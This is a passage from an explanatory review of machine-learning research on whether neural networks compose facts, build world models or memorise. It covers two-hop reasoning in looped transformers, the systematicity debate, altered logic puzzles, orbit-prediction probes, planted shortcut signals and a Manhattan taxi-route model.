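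Their own design, Baton, is a looped transformer with an extra slot at each position in the sentence. After the first pass, the network puts its best guess at the bridge into a slot as a word. The second pass therefore receives "Ruth" much as it would if the text had named her. The table gives accuracy on the second world for three versions of Baton, averaged over four to six runs.

| Version | Answers only: peak | Answers only: end | Every word: peak | Every word: end |
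|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Zhang and Chen relate these results to three conditions. The first is that both steps use the computation that answers single facts. The eight-layer transformer fails this condition because its later layers need their own copies of the facts. Baton-H meets the condition when it trains only on answers. But when it has to predict every word, the position that should work out "Ruth" also has to predict "birthplace", the next word in the sentence, and it learns to do that instead. The other two versions avoid this conflict by working out the bridge in a separate stream that doesn't have to predict a word.

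The second condition is that the bridge enters the second step in the same form as a name in an ordinary sentence. The plain looped transformer does not meet this condition, because its second pass receives Ruth only as a pattern of internal activity, which may not resemble the pattern that the word "Ruth" produces.

The third condition is that the answer position cannot read an answer from the first pass. If it can, the network may learn to copy that answer, and then sentences like "Joan's birthplace is York" no longer train the computation that the second step relies on. This is serious for the second world, because the network is trained on that world's facts only through such sentences. DiscoLoop fails this condition. Baton-Q also fails it, because one slot happens to hold the answer in single-fact sentences.

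The conditions came partly from looking at which networks had failed, so they were likely to fit those failures. Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence. When Baton-H no longer had to predict "birthplace" at the position where it works out the bridge, its peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%. Hiding the offending slot from Baton-Q raised its final accuracy from 29% to 80%. Zhang and Chen predicted the result of the last test before running it. They gave the second pass of Baton-Q₀ the raw internal pattern for the bridge instead of the word, and accuracy on the second world never rose above a few per cent. Accuracy on the first world still reached 92% to 94%, so the second pass had learned to read the raw pattern, but only for entities that had served as bridges in training.

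The conditions do not explain why Baton-Q₀ gets worse when it trains on every word. At the end of training, it still got every single fact about the second world right, and in 17 of 18 runs it still chose the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the problem is mainly in the second step.

One possible cause was the unpredictable words. "Ann's mother's" could be followed by any of ten relations, but the training sentences contain only about two of them for each such opening, and a network can lower its error by memorising which two. Zhang and Chen removed the benefit of memorising by giving all ten relations equal probability in the training targets, and did much the same at the other unpredictable points. Average peak accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still fell to 58% by the end.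 When they also stopped training the network to predict the second relation, all six runs finished at 99% or above. When they dropped that prediction but kept ordinary targets for the other words, five of six runs still ended well below the level of answer-only training. How predicting the relation harms the second step is still unknown.

The paper that introduced DiscoLoop reports nearly perfect scores on new bridges, but Zhang and Chen ran it 32 times without success. In their runs, it worked out an answer in the first pass and copied it in the second. When they blocked the copying, two runs scored 97% and 100%. The original paper leaves out some training settings, and one of those might explain the difference.

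These results come from one sentence pattern and very small networks, and they were less stable with another common way of encoding word positions. Still, they show that networks given the same facts can either succeed or fail completely on new bridges, depending on details unrelated to those facts.

### Hiding the states in between

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) keeps the networks the same and changes only their training data. Each world in the study has 1,024 states, a few actions that lead from one state to another, and a rule. In one world, the rule is that action R always undoes action L, so if L leads from state 7 to state 3, R must lead from 3 back to 7. Detkov and Thomson withheld 10% of one action's transitions, choosing only ones that follow from the rule and the remaining transitions. If they withheld R's transition from 3 to 7, for example,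 state 3 and action R would each appear many times in training, but never together.

The networks trained on short paths, such as taking action L from state 5 to state 9, then L again to state 2. In the usual method, called *next-state training*, the network predicts 9 from "5, L", then 2 from "5, L, 9, L". In *compositional training*, it makes the same two predictions, but the second input is only "5, L, L", without the 9. Each test question involves only one action. The table gives accuracy on the withheld transitions, averaged over four types of network.

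| Rule | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| R undoes L | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| The order of two actions makes no difference | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| C does the same as A followed by B | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Taking A four times leads back to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| A and B do the same | 100% | 100% |

Both methods fitted the training transitions. In the world where R undoes L, using a larger network, making the world up to eight times as big and training for twice as long did not help next-state training.

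A simplified model suggests why hiding the middle state matters. Let each state s have a vector x_s and each action a have a matrix M_a, and let a final matrix U turn the result into a score for every possible state. For one action, the scores are U M_a x_s. Write a(s) for the state that a leads to. In compositional training, the model has to predict where a and then b lead from s, using

U M_b M_a x_s.

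It also has to predict where b leads from a(s), using

U M_b x_{a(s)}.

The right answer is the same in both cases, which encourages the model to make M_a x_s equal to x_{a(s)}. The result of an action then has the same form as a starting point.

Suppose this holds for every transition in the training data. Wherever the data show L leading out of a state u and R leading back, M_R M_L x_u = x_u. With 1,024 states and vectors of only 32 numbers, there are more than enough such states to fix what M_R M_L does to any vector, so M_R M_L must be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Now take a withheld case, where L leads from t to s and the model has never seen R applied to s. Since x_s = M_L x_t,

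M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t,

which is the right answer.

Next-state training puts no such pressure on the model. As in the relabelling argument, replacing every M_a with G M_a and U with U G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves all its one-step predictions unchanged. The model can use one code for the states it starts from and another for the states it arrives at, because nothing in the training data connects "arrived at 3" with "starting from 3".

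Detkov and Thomson checked this in trained versions of the simplified model, using a similarity score that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the world where R undoes L, the similarity between M_a x_s and x_{a(s)} was 0.89 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. The compositionally trained models only approach the exact match that the derivation assumes, but they still got 93% of the withheld transitions right. Zhang and Chen's second condition similarly requires the result of the first step to have the form in which the second step normally receives its input. Zhang and Chen built this into the network, while in Detkov and Thomson's models it came from the training method.

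When the networks made mistakes, they often gave the state that a different action would have led to, as if the two actions did the same thing. These "copy" errors made up 64% of the mistakes after next-state training and 36% after compositional training. They are odd because the training data showed the two actions having different effects in almost every state.

Even with compositional training, the transformers in the world where R undoes L needed 16,000 updates to get half the withheld transitions right, although they had fitted all the training transitions after 1,200.

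### From numbered states to families and homes

Detkov and Thomson then trained language models on Wikidata facts about roughly 500 people, whose names they changed. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also stated the single facts. They then asked four small models for grandparents that the text had never described as such. The models averaged about 1% or less when trained on the first version and 73% when trained on the second. On predecessors and successors, where each relation reverses the other, models trained on the second version scored 45%.

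In a larger test, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters read invented biographies of up to 4,086 people. When the biographies left out the middle person, the models correctly answered 73% to 90% of the withheld questions about grandparents. When the biographies named the middle person, the models correctly answered at most 0.6%, although they did about as well on grandparents they had seen in the question format.

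These figures are weaker evidence of composition than they look. One biography that left out the middle person said that Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling, and the test question asked for her maternal grandfather. A model could answer by learning that the two phrases mean the same thing, without identifying her mother. Detkov and Thomson tested a similar shortcut in the numbered worlds. When they removed every path that led to a withheld answer through A and B, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, so the networks did not always need the shortcut. There is no comparable figure for the language models.

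None of the language models learned to go from "Ines is Dana's parent" to "Dana is Ines's child". One reason seems to be that parents often have several children, so going from a child to the parent and back may lead to a brother or sister. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, a network got 99% of the withheld relationships right. Accuracy fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% at most when the chance was 75% or more. Random false facts that broke the rule to the same degree lowered accuracy about as much.

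The rule that four repetitions of A lead back to the start failed for a different reason. The rule involves only one action, so the network may get no useful practice at starting from state 3 if the transition from 3 by A is missing. Longer paths and ten times as much training made no difference. Adding a second action that left every state unchanged raised accuracy from 0% to 99%, even though that action gives no information about where A leads.

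Accuracy also fell when the networks had to infer one missing transition before they could infer another. With training paths of two actions, they got 95% of the withheld transitions right when these followed directly from the training data, 49% when they depended on another withheld transition, and 15% when there was one more link in the chain. Training on paths of three actions raised accuracy at the second of these levels by 43 percentage points. The networks first learned the transitions that required the fewest earlier inferences. Only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had got the necessary earlier ones right, compared with 11% when the timing was kept but the dependencies between transitions were shuffled. This is consistent with each inference building on earlier ones.

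Compositional training also helped networks that predict what a camera will see as it moves through a building. In scans of real homes, it raised accuracy on withheld moves from 13% to 66%. In a separate test, a program searched such a network's predictions for routes to a goal. When the network had been given next-state training, the program sometimes planned through moves that did not exist, and it failed to reach 40% of the goals in one home. A planner that used only the moves in the training data failed to reach 4%.

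### The dispute over systematicity

In 1988, long before neural networks could handle much language, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a property they called *systematicity*. They argued that a mind that builds thoughts from reusable symbols has this property automatically, whereas a neural network might learn one sentence without the other.

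Lake and Baroni ran an early test with withheld combinations in *Generalization without systematicity*. An older type of network could carry out new commands that differed only slightly from its training examples, but it failed badly when it had to use a new word in ways it had seen only other words used.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a different kind of training met the challenge. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own miniature language. In one such language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. For each task, the network saw a set of examples and had to interpret new phrases, including some that combined words in new ways. Because the meanings changed from task to task, this trained the network to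 learn a language from examples.

On a language reserved for testing, 25 people gave exactly the right response 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled from its answers, and 100% of the time when they took the top answer from their best training run. On an existing test where a network is trained on "jump" only by itself and then must carry out commands like "jump twice", their method cut the error rate from 99% to 0.2%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also found that a network with this kind of training could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

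Lake and Baroni's network got every item wrong on existing tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures. They concluded that the network generalises when a new task resembles its training tasks, but that this training alone won't make a standard network generalise to tasks that don't.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test tasks were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during development. Apart from which word stood for which colour or rule, 179 of them used a set of rules that had already occurred in the training tasks. The network could therefore have memorised sets of rules and used the examples only to work out what each word meant. It also made mistakes that no single misreading would explain. In its worst language, where it got 41% of the answers right, it often treated "twice"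 as "three times". In another, it interpreted some phrases differently from others with the same structure.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that had trained only on strictly correct answers. They gave it 100 new phrases in the language that Lake and Baroni had used to compare the network with people, and tested each phrase with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every pairing, 25 wrong under every pairing, and the other 24 right under only some pairings.

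Goodale and Mascarenhas then examined one phrase that differed by a single colour word from a phrase the network had mastered. The network gave the intended answer in 46% of cases, or about 70% if another way of grouping the words is also accepted. Its success rate depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples, and ranged from 62% for green to 16% for yellow. The network also could not learn a rule that meant "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once", because the rules in its training tasks always produced between two and eight circles. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", though it had practised with three and five.

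Lake suggested privately to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling the examples raised the share of intended answers for that phrase from 46% to 64%, and for yellow from 16% to 41%. They regard this as another sign of fragility, because a systematic learner shouldn't depend on the order of its examples.

It is less clear what the results mean for the claim that the network is *human-like*. People got nearly a fifth of the original test wrong, and nobody has tested them on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do better than the network, and it would be surprising if people had trouble with yellow in particular. But until people take the new tests, the results show only that the network is not fully systematic.

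Their other objection would apply even if the network made no mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could behave systematically, and asked what would explain why minds always do. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, made from two names and one relation. A list of the four would give perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Lake and Baroni could reply that their training method explains this because it rewards systematic behaviour, though by their own account it does so only for tasks like those in training. Either way, scores on withheld phrases cannot answer the question, because it is about how the network reaches its answers.

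### What passing and failing leave open

A network can pass a held-out test with a shortcut that also covers the withheld cases. For example, answering with the person's own birthplace would probably work for Carl if it worked for nearly everyone in training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* and Zhang and Chen prevented this kind of shortcut by assigning facts at random, but ordinary text does not have this protection. Random assignment does not remove every shortcut, and some models pass held-out tests without ever recovering the bridge entity.

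A failure can be just as misleading, because a network may carry out part of a decomposition correctly and then not use the result. The networks that never correctly answered a question built from the isolated 5% of facts still completed the first step, representing the right bridge in their middle layers just as they did when they succeeded. In Zhang and Chen's test with the raw internal pattern, the network identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions about the second world but answered almost none of them correctly.

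## Experiments that change the problem or add new facts

Unlike tests on withheld combinations, some tests change something about the world the model was trained on and check which answers change with it. If Ruth's birthplace is corrected to York, for example, a model with a decomposed mapping should change its answer about where Ann's mother was born, while a model that stored "Leeds" as the answer should still give it. Researchers have applied the same idea by altering one clue in logic puzzles and by asking models for physical quantities they had never had to predict.

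### New facts in a trained network

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught new facts to looped transformers, which use the same layers for both steps of a two-step question. They followed the design of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, keeping 5% of the 40,000 single facts out of all two-step training questions.

They used a *logit lens* to find out whether a network works out the bridge entity. The last stage of a transformer turns its internal activity into a score for every possible output. The logit lens applies that stage to the activity in an earlier layer. If "Ruth" gets the highest score during the question about Ann's mother, the bridge counts as found. The lens would miss Ruth if the middle layers represented her in a different code from the last layer. As with a probe, finding Ruth doesn't show that the network uses that information to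 answer.

The networks fitted their training data after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the lens began to find the right bridge in questions built from reserved facts, but the networks needed about a million steps to answer those questions reliably. He and colleagues then added training questions that paired a reserved fact with an ordinary one, with the reserved fact as the first reasoning step in some questions and the second in others. With these additions, the networks answered the questions built from reserved facts reliably within 300,000 training steps, and every right answer came with a readable bridge.

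When the added questions used reserved facts only as second steps, accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the lens did not show the bridge. He and colleagues call these networks "fake grokked".

The name may be misleading. Because the facts were random and the training data never included the test answers, a network that gets them right must carry information about the bridge from one fact to the other, presumably in a form that the lens could not read.

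The networks' response to new facts is better evidence that they differed. He and colleagues taught them 2,000 more facts about familiar entities, along with 8,000 old facts and two-step questions that depended only on the old facts. The networks with a readable bridge could often use a new fact as a first step straight away. In Ann's family, a network that had just learned that Ben's godmother is Ruth could say where Ben's godmother was born. But these networks could not use a new fact as a second step. After learning that Ruth worked for the post office, a network still got from Ann to Ruth, but not from Ruth to the post office. The fake-grokked networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, although they had done about as well on the original test.

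So even the better networks had not learned a second step that works for any fact they store. One possible reason is the mismatch Zhang and Chen found between the internal pattern for Ruth and her name when the bridge was new. The networks needed either another long period of training or many more examples to use the new facts in second steps.

He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions, because a training run could take more than a million steps. They don't know in general which training data produce fake-grokked models, and their results cover only looped transformers.

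### Truth-tellers and liars

Researchers can test a model by altering a puzzle, without teaching the model anything new. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a liar," and Ben says, "We are both truth-tellers." If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a truth-teller, but her statement about him would be false, which is impossible. So Ben is a liar, and Ann, who said so, is a truth-teller.

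If Ben's statement is changed to "We are not both truth-tellers," Ann's statement still means that exactly one of them tells the truth, so Ben's new statement is true and Ann is now the liar instead of Ben. A model that works out who is lying should name Ann, while one that has stored the original solution will still name Ben.

The memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

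A model scores 1 on the Ann and Ben puzzle if it solves the original but not the altered version, and 0 otherwise. Because a model that gets the original wrong also scores 0, a low score is a good sign only if accuracy on the original puzzles is high. If a model solves nine of ten original puzzles and still solves four of those nine after the change, its overall score is (9 − 4)/10, or 0.5.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. On training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5. Changes to the logic lowered accuracy more than changes to the wording, such as unusual names or a different order of statements, with one exception. When "knights", who normally tell the truth in these puzzles, were made to always lie, accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have kept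 to the usual idea of a knight, which is a different fault from remembering a particular puzzle.

A poor reasoner that guesses would also solve only one version of many puzzles, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove memorisation. But the models were generally less consistent on puzzles from their training set than on unseen ones, which guessing would not explain.

The same training also made the models better at unseen puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on both larger and smaller ones, even when the training data gave only the answers. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, it failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved, but its memorisation score still rose because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 90% while the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score rises from 0.32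 to 0.54.

### Familiar puzzles and retold problems

Later studies found similar failures in models that nobody had fine-tuned on the puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) took 25 well-known logic puzzles and made 149 altered versions that required the same kind of reasoning but had different solutions. Eleven leading models of the time solved almost all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the original solution.

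*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested directly for memorised text by giving nine models the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking for the rest. The models that completed more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The paper interprets this as a sign of retrieval. But a more capable model may both remember more text and reason better, and a comparison of nine models can't separate these two explanations.

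In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far the benefit of training extends beyond the training problems. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 programming problems and tested it on increasingly distant variants. They compared training methods at points where the trained models solved about the same number of original problems, so that better memory would not be mistaken for better transfer. They also tested the untrained model with a worked solution to the original problem in its prompt.

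| Test problem | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning | Solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 26% | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| The original, in another programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% | 57% |
| The same task with a new story | 29% | 29% | 43% | 63% |
| A different problem of the same type | 24% | 18% | 32% | 17% |
| An unrelated problem | 22% | 20% | 34% | 10% |

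Fine-tuning on solutions helped when the programming language changed but not when the story changed, even though the same program would still have worked. The new stories were not too obscure for the model, since it solved 63% of these problems when given the original solution. Reinforcement learning helped even with the retold problems, but it also raised accuracy on unrelated problems by 12 percentage points, so part of its benefit was probably a general improvement in programming. Each row has only 64 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

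### What a model learns from a few examples

If a model already represents the state of the world, it should easily learn a new quantity that depends on that state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test doesn't read the model's internal activity.

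In the simplest case, a marker starts at the first of five positions on a line, and each input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both leave it at position 2. The test goes as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves with the labels of their final positions.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat this with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
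5. Check how often two lists get the same prediction.

If the model extends the examples by position, each copy should give the same label to two lists that end in the same place, and lists that end in different places should often get different labels. Each prediction has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on lists of moves always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.27 and 0.74. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored much higher after training, at 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, training did not improve either of the transformer's scores.

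Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, its boards often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network may have a shared state that leaves out whatever it doesn't need to predict moves, as when a model merges Ruth and Joan. These results don't look like what a table of whole games would produce.

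In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Newtonian mechanics calculates the planets' motion from masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they took these as the state. But when they fine-tuned copies of the transformer on simple functions of this state, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

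They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, the model predicted the others poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not involve distance at all. When a model with access to the true state made the predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

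Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this part of the conclusion, because a search for formulas will return one even if the predictions are mostly noise. The poor predictions are harder to dismiss. The model also failed a version of the test with only two bodies of similar mass, where it was given part of each test orbit during fine-tuning.

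### Present, but hard to use

A model could represent the state and still fail this test, because fine-tuning changes the network to fit the new examples. It may rely on whatever is easiest to use, or damage the existing representation. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of internal values. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 when the whole network was fine-tuned. A linear readout of the original inputs reached 0.45, so the network had done part of the force calculation.

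Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, but not of mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In another experiment, networks predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and a linear readout of the energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, which suggests that the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning. In the line and Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues guarded against this by also testing untrained networks.

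In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined whether the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law because of how it receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues could recover only a rough map of positions from the released model, using a linear fit that explained 86% of the variation. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, so they think the rough map was enough to prevent the model from learning the law.

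They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, and what each network represented depended on how many past positions it was given. With only the last two, a network represented the force almost perfectly (a linear readout explained 99.9% of the variation). With the last 100, it instead represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and was better at predicting positions far ahead. This second kind of network still had a world state even though it did not represent the force, but that state was made up of quantities that do not appear in Newton's law.

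Liu and colleagues could still read the force fairly well from the networks that represented ellipses, explaining about 90% of its variation. Internò and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to about 83%. Their result therefore shows that the network contains a good deal of information about the force, but not that it uses the force to calculate orbits.

Vafa and colleagues say that their test is about how a model learns, not what its representations contain. If their result is read as a claim about learning, the objection does not undermine it. Given a few forces, the orbit model did not generalize from them according to Newton's law. Whether it had the necessary information is a separate question, and fine-tuning is a poor way to answer it.

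### Planting a shortcut

A model can fail any of these experiments for several reasons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, narrowed these down by adding a shortcut, a signal that always matched the answer in training but not in the test. If a model gives the signal's value as its answer in the test, we know it has learned to copy the signal.

Researchers trained small transformers to write out the steps of nested calculations, keeping only the last digit of each result. In one task, an inner calculation gives a digit z, and the final answer is the last digit of z⁴ + y. During training, y was always the digit that made the final answer equal to z. For example, if z is 3, z⁴ is 81, which leaves 1, so y is 2 and the answer is 3. In the test, y could be any digit. If z is 3 and y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that has learned to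 copy z will still answer 3.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same design that could see only the current part of the calculation. At the final step it saw the last digit of z⁴, which is 1 whether z is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it could not work out z and copy it. The table shows results for six signals, with 300 test calculations each. The shortcut rate is how often the model that saw everything gave the signal's value after the signal stopped being reliable.

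| Planted signal | Accuracy while the signal held | Accuracy after it broke | Shortcut rate | Accuracy of the restricted model after it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an inner calculation | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number used in a hidden step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
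| Sum of the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is in an odd or even position | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

For the first five signals, a random digit would match the signal only about one time in ten, so these rates are strong evidence that the model had learned the shortcut. In the last task, the answer is yes or no and the signal is always wrong in the test, so the shortcut rate is the same as the error rate. But guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%, not 90%.

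The shortcut sometimes replaced only part of the calculation. The model had to work out z before it could copy it, and it evidently did so in at least nine cases out of ten. At the final step, it wrongly used an earlier result instead of adding two numbers. A model can therefore write out correct intermediate steps and still not derive its answer from them in the intended way.

Yang and colleagues explain the results by the preference for short rules. They prove that if a model that sees everything has found a rule shorter than any that uses only the current part, it must change its answer to at least one familiar part when that part appears alone. If no answer changed, the same rule would work for a model that sees only the current part, contradicting the assumption that every such rule is longer.

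We can't infer from the high shortcut rates how often models take shortcuts in ordinary use, because these signals were perfectly reliable throughout training. Real-world signals usually have exceptions, which make them less useful.

### What each design can rule out

The four designs differ in what a success excludes, and in what else could explain a failure.

| Change | What a success rules out | What else could cause a failure |
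|---|---|---|
| Teach new facts | A fixed store of whole answers | A second step that cannot use recently learned facts |
| Alter a puzzle | Repeating the original solution | Weak reasoning, or overlooking the change |
| Teach a new quantity from a few examples | Extending examples in ways unrelated to the proposed state | Damage from fine-tuning, or a different state that also works |
| Break a planted signal | Relying on that signal | Difficulty with the new inputs, unless the wrong answers match the signal |

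A model that succeeds after a planted signal is broken may still rely on shortcuts that nobody planted. For altered puzzles, it helps to record which wrong answers a model gives, as well as how many. If Ben's statement has changed and the model still calls him the liar, that is evidence of a remembered solution, whereas calling both speakers liars is more likely to be a mistake in reasoning.

Success also doesn't show which state a model uses. Networks that represented forces and networks that represented ellipses both predicted orbits well. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that behavioural scores alone could not show which world-modelling abilities a map-trained network had.

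## Evidence from inside the network

Besides testing a network's answers, researchers can examine its internal activity for evidence of how it produces them. In one well-studied case, the two methods led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

### A tangled map of Manhattan

Before the orbit experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks were never given it. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and the third, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 91 million random walks.

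Nearly 100% of the networks' next moves were legal, meaning that a street led that way from the taxi's current position. This test is weaker than it sounds, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

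They therefore looked at whole continuations of a journey. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination allow the same continuations, while routes that lead to different intersections allow different sets of continuations. The random-walk network distinguished routes to different intersections almost perfectly. But it scored only 0.50 out of 1 on *compression*, which tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The two shortest-route networks did badly on both tests, with compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05.

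Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's journeys. They generated journeys between 6,400 pairs of places and added a street to the real map only when they could not explain a move without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they took correct journeys and randomly changed moves at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from these journeys was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the distortions in the network's map.

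Detours also led the networks to produce invalid journeys. When Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of the random-walk network's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, only 51% of its journeys remained valid. The two shortest-route networks were far more fragile. Replacing 10% of their moves with random legal ones cut their shares of valid journeys from 99% to 8% and from 96% to 3%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

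### Inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas read the taxi's position from the internal activity of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activity in one layer over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection a signature of 1,600 numbers. To find the taxi's position at a given moment, they picked the intersection whose signature was closest to the layer's current activity. On journeys not used in the averaging, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

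They then tested whether the network uses these signatures. Suppose a taxi's destination is one move east of intersection X and one move south of intersection T. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the signature of X from the network's activity and added the signature of T. The moves in the input still led to X, but if the network relies on the signature, it should now choose south instead of east.

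In the 200 cases used to choose the strength of the edit, the network made the move that was right for T 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when the edit used the signatures of random intersections. A larger test covered 4,202 intersections in nearly 25,000 cases. For 94% of the intersections, the edit worked more than half the time.

A map also needs to show how streets connect intersections. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the network's current activity, the signature of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the targets. In a second test, the researchers inserted an intersection's signature, gave the network a move and checked which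 signature grew most. The correct next intersection's signature grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was in the top five for 93.3%.

The network has a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Removing it reduced the share of successful journeys from 94% to 23% for the most distant destinations, but more than 99% of the moves were still legal. Following the streets and heading for the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network's activity.

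### How a good map produces bad journeys

The errors arise because the signatures overlap. The 4,516 signatures cannot all be independent, since 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. Activity that represents one intersection also partly matches the signatures of others. Researchers call this way of storing many features in a small space *superposition*. The overlap normally does little harm because the right signature is much stronger than the rest. If that signature weakens or the other activity grows, a wrong intersection can dominate, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

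Beckmann and colleagues caused such errors deliberately. In 400 cases where the network had the right position, they pushed its activity towards a particular wrong intersection. The strongest push made the next move illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a push in a random direction. Every illegal move that followed a push towards a wrong intersection would have been legal at that intersection.

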